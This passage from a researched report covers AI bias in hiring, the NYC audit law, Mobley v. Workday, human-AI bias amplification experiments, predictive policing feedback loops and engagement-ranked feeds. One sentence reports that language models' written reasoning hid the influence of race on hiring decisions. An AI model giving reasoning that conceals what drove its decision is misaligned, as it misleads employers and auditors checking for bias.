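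The consequences of a high score matter at least as much as the choice of criterion. A false positive is much less harmful if a high score leads to help finding a job than if it leads to prison. The criteria also conflict when people make the predictions, as when a judge sorts defendants into high and low risk, but usually no one counts the errors.

### Why polite models can still make biased decisions

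Preference training works on one answer at a time. A rater can mark down a chatbot's answer for saying that women are bad at engineering, but when the chatbot declines to shortlist a particular woman for an engineering job, its answer looks like a reasonable rejection of one applicant. The bias is visible only in the pattern across many applicants. Reliably detecting a difference between shortlisting rates of 30% and 27% takes about 3,500 applicants in each group, unless the applicants are matched. Raters don't see anywhere near that many, so training does little to change the model's decisions.

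Training on human ratings can also teach a model to answer carefully when a question names a race, because such questions resemble the ones raters marked, while leaving its other associations intact. That would explain the difference between open and hidden bias in the dialect experiments.

### What debiasing achieves and costs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate, but Karvonen and Marks found that this can work in a simple hiring test and fail once the prompt includes realistic details about the employer. Deleting names from CVs is also easy, but it leaves many other clues. In the same tests, models inferred race from the college an applicant had attended. Their written reasoning gave no sign that race had affected the decision, so an employer who checked it for bias would have been falsely reassured.

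Developers can instead train a model on matched examples to give the same answer when only the group changes. Kondapally and colleagues' mixed results with dialect suggest that the benefit may not carry over to a new form of the question. Developers also have to write examples for every group and every kind of decision they want to cover.

The most successful method that Karvonen and Marks tested changes the model's internal calculations. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks compared these numbers for texts associated with different races and sexes, and found the direction in which they differed. They then adjusted the model so that every applicant had the same neutral value along that direction. Gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12%, typically fell below 1% and were always below 2.5%. The models lost little of their general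 ability.

This is a strong result, but the method requires altering the model, so the researchers used openly available ones. An employer that uses a commercial chatbot usually can't alter it and has to rely on the developer to make the correction. The method also removes only the characteristics that somebody has thought to look for. Correcting for race and sex doesn't prevent bias against an applicant for being 58 or having a stammer. Sometimes the information is also needed. For example, a medical model that ignored a patient's sex would be bad at judging when to consider pregnancy.

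### New York City's hiring-audit law

Employers have little reason to pay for any of this if nobody checks. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias and applicants have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

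The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. This tests for equal selection rates, a criterion neither side used in the COMPAS dispute. Employers must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require auditors to test for age or disability bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

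Few employers have published audits. A study led by Cornell University researchers found audits from only 18 of 391 employers. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, one reason is that the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers have broad discretion to decide whether theirs do. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used hiring software.

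A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the company might not use a covered tool in New York. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and an employer whose tool does badly has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The published results are therefore probably better than those of a typical tool.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but applicants often don't know that software has screened them. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale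 advised clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can also sue. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Mobley says he sent more than 100 applications to companies that use the software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The suit alleges that Workday's AI disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, partly because it learns from employers' existing workforces (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

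Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim proceed, so the plaintiffs can challenge a seemingly neutral practice for disproportionately harming a protected group. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she also ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, since they had plausibly delegated some of their screening to it. If that view prevails, a vendor could not escape responsibility just because it doesn't do the hiring.

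The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked it to certify broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed that request in November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

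Rejections alone can't settle the question, because most applications would fail under any system. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Workday says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not. This doesn't settle the question either, because the rates of rejection and silence for different groups could still differ between the two sets of employers. The data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

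Workday's own tests might help. The company told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. But according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot see it. Bussing, an employment lawyer, advises employers in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* to audit their hiring outcomes and, if they are worried, to involve a lawyer who can help "protect the information".

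## Can AI make a human bias larger?

AI can turn a slight human bias into a large one, and people who work with the system can then pick up part of the enlarged bias. Experiments have shown both steps. It is much less certain that the bias keeps growing in ordinary use, as each new system learns from people the last one influenced.

### The sad faces experiment

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this cycle in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They chose it 57% of the time in the first block of trials, and the bias shrank with practice.

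Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad, it classified 65% as more sad.

Next, 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the network. On each trial with the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted. Working alone, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, this rose to 56.3% of first answers on average, and to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

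Bias did not grow this way in chains made up only of people. A second group of 50 studied the first group's answers and then chose "more sad" for 54.8% of new arrays, not significantly more than the first group. A third group chose it 51.5% of the time when they saw the second group's answers, compared with 50.6% when they worked alone.

The network's answers were more biased than the second group's, so this comparison alone can't show whether people respond differently to AI. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels. When they presented the network's answers as another person's, "more sad" choices rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. When they presented human answers as an AI's, those choices rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both rises were about half as large as when the network was correctly labelled. The label had a particularly strong effect on how often people changed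 their own answers. They did so in 11% of disagreements with answers they knew were human, and in 32% when they believed that human answers came from an AI.

This deference helps people when the system is right. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with one that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about 2 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments in which people spent longer with one algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot's measures showed equally strong influences.

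### Why the network exaggerated

Suppose the faces gave the network no useful information, and 53% of the labels said "sad" at random. If the network answers "sad" for a share q of the arrays, the share of labels it can expect to match is:

0.53q + 0.47(1 − q) = 0.47 + 0.06q

The network matches the most labels when it always answers "sad" (q = 1). It then matches 53% of them, compared with 50.2% if it copied the proportions in the labels and answered "sad" 53% of the time. Training favours matching more labels, so the network ends up answering "sad" every time, and a 3-point bias becomes a 50-point bias.

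Real faces carry information, so the network exaggerates the bias only where the label is hard to predict. In a hypothetical set of 100 arrays, 35 are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are too close to call. People label the clear ones correctly and call 60% of the close ones "sad", which makes 35 + 18 = 53 "sad" answers. "Sad" is the best guess at the label for each close array, so a network trained on these answers labels all 30 "sad", for a total of 65.

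To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on four sets of labels:

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| True answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
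| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The last three sets had the same bias, but the network's bias ranged from 3 to 50 points depending on how noisy the labels were. Cleaner labels prevent the exaggeration because the faces then predict the label better than guessing the same label every time. In the second set, about 94% of the happy arrays had the right label, so "happy" was still the best guess for a happy array.

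The network trained on participants' answers was five times as biased as the participants, but it was also slightly more accurate. A manager who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the network.

Cleaner labels here means labels closer to the truth. A majority vote among several people wouldn't be enough, because on a close case it turns a 60% lean into a unanimous verdict, just as the network does. In hiring there is often no independent truth to check against. The system can partly remedy this by reporting a probability, such as a 60% chance that a person would say "sad", instead of a verdict. This keeps the original bias but doesn't enlarge it, unless the system's users treat everything above 50% as a yes.

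### Image generators

An image generator can produce different images for the same prompt, and its training pushes it to reproduce the whole mix of images it has seen. The majority-guess argument therefore gives less reason to expect exaggeration. Even so, early generators produced a more lopsided mix of images than the real world would give.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. An automated measure classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, although only 56% of software developers in the US identified as white. It classed every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. Some images reversed the real pattern instead of exaggerating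 it. A larger share of cooks than of chefs are white in the labour statistics, but the generator made most cooks non-white and most chefs white, perhaps because chefs have more prestige and nearly double the pay.

Rewording the request did not always help. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin. OpenAI's DALL·E, which had safeguards against stereotypes, produced a range of skin tones for occupations. But when asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed her listening to someone else. These systems date from 2022, so the figures do not describe current generators.

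A system amplifies bias when its output is more skewed than its training data, so exceeding the gaps in the labour market is not enough to show amplification. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images of 62 occupations with the captioned web images used to train it. For each occupation, the paper measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated images, then subtracted the same distance for the training images. On average, the generated images were 12.6 percentage points more skewed.

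Most of this difference arose because requests such as "an engineer" did not mention sex, while many of the training captions did. People tend to mention someone's sex in a caption when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions mentioned sex for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Women made up 25% of all engineers in the training images, but 10% of those whose captions did not mention sex and 10% of those in the generated images. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated images only with training images whose captions were worded like the requests and did not mention sex, the average gap fell to 4.4 points.

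By this measure, the generator itself amplified the bias only a little. It had learned the human habit of treating a male engineer as the default. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets nine men out of ten, but the source of the bias affects the remedy. Adding more pictures of women engineers won't help much if all their captions say "female engineer".

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether such images affect the people who see them. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of financial managers, and 85% of those shown were white men. Participants looked at six photographs, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked white men 32% of the time before seeing a series of the generated images for 1.5 seconds each, and 38% of the time afterward. The rate did not rise in a control group that saw abstract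 patterns instead.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of three studies, which showed simulated image-generator output to 1,881 participants and measured how readily they associated brilliance with men. Stereotyped images did not strengthen the association compared with pictures of neutral objects, though it was already fairly strong, which may have left little room for an increase. Images that went against the stereotype weakened it, although fewer than 5% of participants said they preferred such images. The lack of an increase need not contradict Glickman and Sharot's result, since they measured a deliberate choice rather than an automatic association.

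### Predictive policing

A system can also enlarge an error by influencing which data it receives next. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its software wrongly rates a group as risky and the bank turns them down, it will never see the repayments that would have corrected the mistake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "sampling feedback loop" for cases where a system's decisions change which people it assesses. Feeds that rank posts by past clicks have a related loop, and long conversations between a chatbot and a vulnerable user may have one too.

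Predictive policing software uses crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police patrol those places. The crimes they record there go into the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours. Each colour stands for a district, and each ball for a crime on record there. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol that district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

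If both districts have the same crime rate, patrols should be split evenly, but nothing in the process moves them towards an even split. The long-run split is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. A district that begins with more recorded crime will probably keep receiving more patrols, even though it is no more dangerous.

Now suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. If a and b are the two districts' shares of patrols, B's expected share of new records is:

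11b / (10a + 11b)

When patrols are split evenly, B produces 52.4% of the records. If police divide next month's patrols according to this month's records, B gets 52.4% of the patrols and then produces 54.8% of the records. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth every month. A one-point difference in crime therefore gives B about 92% of the patrols after 25 months and 99% after 50.

Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols in their urn model too, but the drift is slow because the basic urn never discards a record. With these crime rates and equal records at the start, B's record would have to grow more than 30 billion-fold before B had 90% of the patrols. The loop becomes a practical concern when software discards old records, as in the researchers' simulations of the commercial program PredPol, which they trained on only the previous 180 days of data.

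Those simulations used past police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Based on the estimates, the district with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between it and the district with the second most. An urn model that gave old records less and less weight ended up sending all of those patrols to the first district. PredPol's forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right split. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the urn model's error but did not remove it.

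The proposed fix is to discard crime records from each district in proportion to how often police visit it. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the fix discards 90% of the records of crimes that officers discover there. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the right split between districts, and a police force could do it without changing the software.

Ensign and colleagues used mathematics and simulation, so their evidence shows how a loop could arise but not how often one has. They assume that officers find crime at its true rate and that patrols don't deter any. A field test would need to compare several years of police records with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. The loop is probably weaker for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them.

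### Can a human reviewer stop the bias?

Many organisations rely on a person to catch biased recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 online participants who chose candidates for 16 jobs. Each scenario offered two white men, two equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to pick three of the five, so anyone who left out the unqualified man had to favour one group. The AI recommendations were simulated, and in the "moderate" condition their bias matched the average the researchers had measured in three real language models.

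Participants showed no significant preference when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. For well-paid jobs without AI, they favoured white candidates in 49% of scenarios. This rose to 75% when the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates and 90% when it recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants matched the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and were slightly less biased than the AI when its bias was extreme, so they passed the bias on without enlarging it.

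The four qualified candidates in this experiment were equally good, so following the AI's recommendation was an easy and reasonable way to break the tie. Professional recruiters who could see a difference in quality might resist more. But a low opinion of the AI gave limited protection. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

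An AI's influence on people's judgements can continue after it stops helping them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had students diagnose an invented disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common in a tissue sample. A simulated AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about the other ten, which were all of one type. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In a second experiment, participants kept making the same errors after the AI's recommendations stopped.

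Warning people about AI errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute report that people copied fewer errors when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who were warned and given the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

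The design of the reviewer's job matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Requiring some of them to type in a correction for each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments had no consistent effect. An organisation that wants careful reviewers should therefore make disagreeing with the AI as easy as agreeing.

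### Does the bias keep growing?

Companies often use human checks of this kind to prepare training data, so errors that reviewers miss can reach the next model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that biases therefore compound, making each new model more biased than the last. Experiments support the individual steps of this cycle, but the evidence for compounding is much weaker.

In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, a network learned from people and new participants learned from the network, but no second network then learned from those participants. They were less biased than the network, though a second network might have enlarged their bias again. In practice, the bias could stop growing because new training data also come from people who never used the earlier system, or because developers correct the labels between versions.

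No independent team appears to have published an exact repeat of the faces experiment. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest support, with four experiments involving 782 people. Participants used recommendations based on descriptions by GPT-3.5 to form first impressions of characters. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes increased participants' stereotyping above its starting level, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed it.

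Independent replication matters because research practices in this field are weak. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that many such experiments have too few participants, and that fewer than 10% of the papers Collins has read make their data openly available. Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment had 50 people in each group, which is enough to detect an effect as large as the one they found with the network but may have been too few to detect a small increase in bias in the human-only chain.

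There is even less evidence from real workplaces. Vicente and Matute cite a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions, apparently without their intending it. This suggests that people learn from these systems at work as well as in experiments, though the clinicians' decisions did not necessarily get worse.

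## What do feeds built for engagement do to their users?

Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement show people angrier and more partisan material than they would otherwise see, and keep many of them scrolling longer than they would like. Experiments have found much smaller effects on users' beliefs and feelings. Researchers still disagree about whether feeds have damaged teenagers' mental health.

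### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because it has published much of its code. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. A model predicts how likely the user is to reply to each post, repost it, like it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results:

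score = (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (repost weight × chance of a repost) + (like weight × chance of a like) + …

It then sorts the posts by score, removes any that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes in advertisements.

In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report. One reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes. Here is how three posts would have scored for an imaginary user, counting only these three actions:

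| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score | Does the user want more posts like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at the user's political party | 8% | 2% | 2% | 1.11 | No |
| A friend's holiday photograph | 3% | 1% | 40% | 0.62 | Yes |
| A guide to voting in a local election | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.29 | Yes |

The insult comes first because the user is likely to argue with it, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. X cut the reply weight to 5 in August 2026. If the other weights stayed the same, the insult would still come first, scoring 0.43 to the photograph's 0.36. The photograph would overtake it only if the reply weight fell below 3.6.

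X's model also predicts negative feedback, such as a request to see fewer posts like it, and a strong enough prediction could move the insult lower in the feed. But most people who dislike a post scroll past it, so the model learns from far fewer examples of negative feedback than of likes and replies.

Outsiders can't check what X's live system does. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the public code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 unless X has chosen another number. X's language model, Grok, now labels posts and influences their ranking, and X has not published Grok's instructions or internal workings.

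### What people click on and what they endorse

Someone may read forty comments under a post about a celebrity's divorce and then wish they had never seen it. Economists would call the reading a revealed preference and the regret a stated one. Platforms record every click but rarely ask users for their opinions, so feeds learn mostly from revealed preferences.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 SD) than the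 newest ones, and left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17 SD).

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Outside politics, then, ranking by engagement probably picks better tweets than showing the newest ones.

Both sets of tweets depended on whom the users followed, although the ranked feed could also include tweets from strangers. Comparing the two sets therefore helps separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement but could not show whether people had simply followed angry accounts. The separation is imperfect, since people often find accounts to follow through the ranked feed.

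Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that picked each user's ten favourite tweets from the same pool of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Attacks on the other party remained about as common, because users were happy to see them. A larger pool might have offered more civil tweets from opponents, but the result suggests that asking people what they want may not fix political feeds.

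### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

In the late 2010s many journalists and researchers suspected that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers step by step towards extremist videos. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues followed people who commented on videos from 349 channels and found that many moved over the years from milder channels to more extreme ones. That pattern would also appear if people whose views were hardening looked for more extreme videos themselves.

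Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. They found that subscriptions and external links helped lead people to alternative and extremist channels. The viewers of those channels were a small group, and many had expressed strong racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of such videos, so the study can't rule out that the earlier system led people to them.

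Audits of YouTube using automated accounts have produced different results. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts on videos with different political leanings, and found that YouTube recommended videos matching each account's leaning and, particularly for accounts on the right, increasingly extreme ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had programs copy real people's viewing histories and then follow only the recommendations. The programs ended up watching less partisan material than the people they had copied, who kept making their own choices. Both findings can be true, because recommendations can lean towards a viewer's politics and still be less partisan than the videos the viewer would choose.

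Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube to test the effect on their opinions. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The experiments covered only short periods of viewing, so they provide little evidence about the effects of watching every night for a year.

### Turning the ranking off

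During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The three-month experiment included roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

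When Facebook users were switched from a ranked feed to a newest-first one, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

Other experiments in the project had similar results. One cut the content that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks from 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

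Michael Wagner, the project's independent academic observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. In a letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so for part of the experiment the comparison group was not using the ordinary feed.

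### Turning it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had used the newest-first feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

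Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Turning the ranking off did not move opinions back. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

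Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from the accounts users followed. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, some users followed the accounts that posted them, and those accounts kept appearing after the ranking was turned off. This would also help explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had used a ranked feed for years before researchers turned it off. But only 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed any conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not, so followed accounts are probably only part of the reason. People who had been avoiding the ranked feed may also have responded to it differently from everyone else.

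Turning a whole ranking system on or off changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, that changed only the ranking of certain political posts. The participants were 1,256 American X users who installed a browser extension that moved these posts up or down their feeds. A language model identified the posts to move, which combined several kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party's supporters or approval of political violence.

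The extension left the feed alone for three days and then changed it for seven. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw about 90% fewer hostile posts became warmer by 2.1 degrees, and those who saw more became cooler by 2.5. The margins of error were wide, and the 2.1-degree increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions.

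### Why exposure changed more than attitudes

Most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. According to Iyer, posts with links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw there around the 2020 election. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which excluded people with hardly any politics in their feeds, posts about politics or social issues made up 32% of what participants saw. The definitions differ, but an experiment that reorders a Facebook feed mostly reorders nonpolitical posts, such as family news and recipes.

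Changing a feed can also have effects that cancel out. On Facebook, the newest-first feed showed users more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones, which might push attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues did not have this problem because they moved only posts they expected to increase hostility.

In the X experiment, opinions changed but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this may be because some attitudes change more easily than others. A person who has voted Republican for thirty years is unlikely to stop after seven weeks with a different feed, but may not yet have a firm opinion about a new criminal investigation.

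These experiments also can't properly measure how ranking changes what people post. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everybody else keeps posting for the old ranking. A politician who has learned that insults spread further will go on insulting people, and those insults will appear in the newest-first feeds too. If ranking affects politics mainly by changing what people write, randomising who sees which feed will miss most of the effect. The experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months has little effect on their deeper political loyalties, but much weaker evidence about how ranking has affected politics as a whole.

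### How much use do people regret?

Ranking clearly increases the time people spend on a platform, since people given newest-first feeds on Facebook and Instagram used the platforms less. Time spent is easier to measure than political opinion, but it is harder to tell how much of that time people wanted to spend.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) use "addiction" in an economist's sense, a mixture of habit and poor self-control, rather than as a diagnosis. For their study, about 2,000 American adults let an app record how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones in spring 2020. The researchers offered some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use over three weeks, and it fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps for 19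 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. If their use depended only on how enjoyable the apps were that day, it would have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped, so part of it was habit.

Other participants received a tool that let them set daily limits on their apps. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, without being paid. This suggests that they had been spending more time on the apps than they planned to, since otherwise they would have had no reason to set limits.

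The researchers then built a model of someone who plans to use an app for a certain time but is tempted to keep going once it is open. They fitted it to the results of both tests, participants' predictions of their own use, and what participants would pay for the limits. The model estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of use. The tool cut use by only 16% because some participants could override their limits, and because people set their limits too high when they underestimate how tempted they will be.

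The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions and comes from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. It includes the use of web browsers, which have no feed, and does not show how much of the problem comes from ranking, since people also stayed up too late watching television. Still, it implies that people would give up a substantial part of their use if they could stick to their plans, but would keep more than two thirds of it.

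### What happens when people leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, and they became less polarised on political issues but also knew less about the news. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook less than the control group.

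*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports a much larger trial, which found a smaller benefit. Before the election, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users left their platform for either six weeks or one. Leaving for six weeks rather than one improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD on Facebook and 0.04 SD on Instagram. Participants knew they had left, so their expectations may explain part of even this small improvement. Leaving also reduced political participation, mostly online, and Facebook users who left knew less about general news.

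People who leave on their own also lose touch with friends who stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that, on average, American college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many students seem to use these apps mainly because other students do. If so, daily use is a poor guide to whether people are glad the app exists, and a trial in which a few people leave will underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving.

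### The dispute over teenagers

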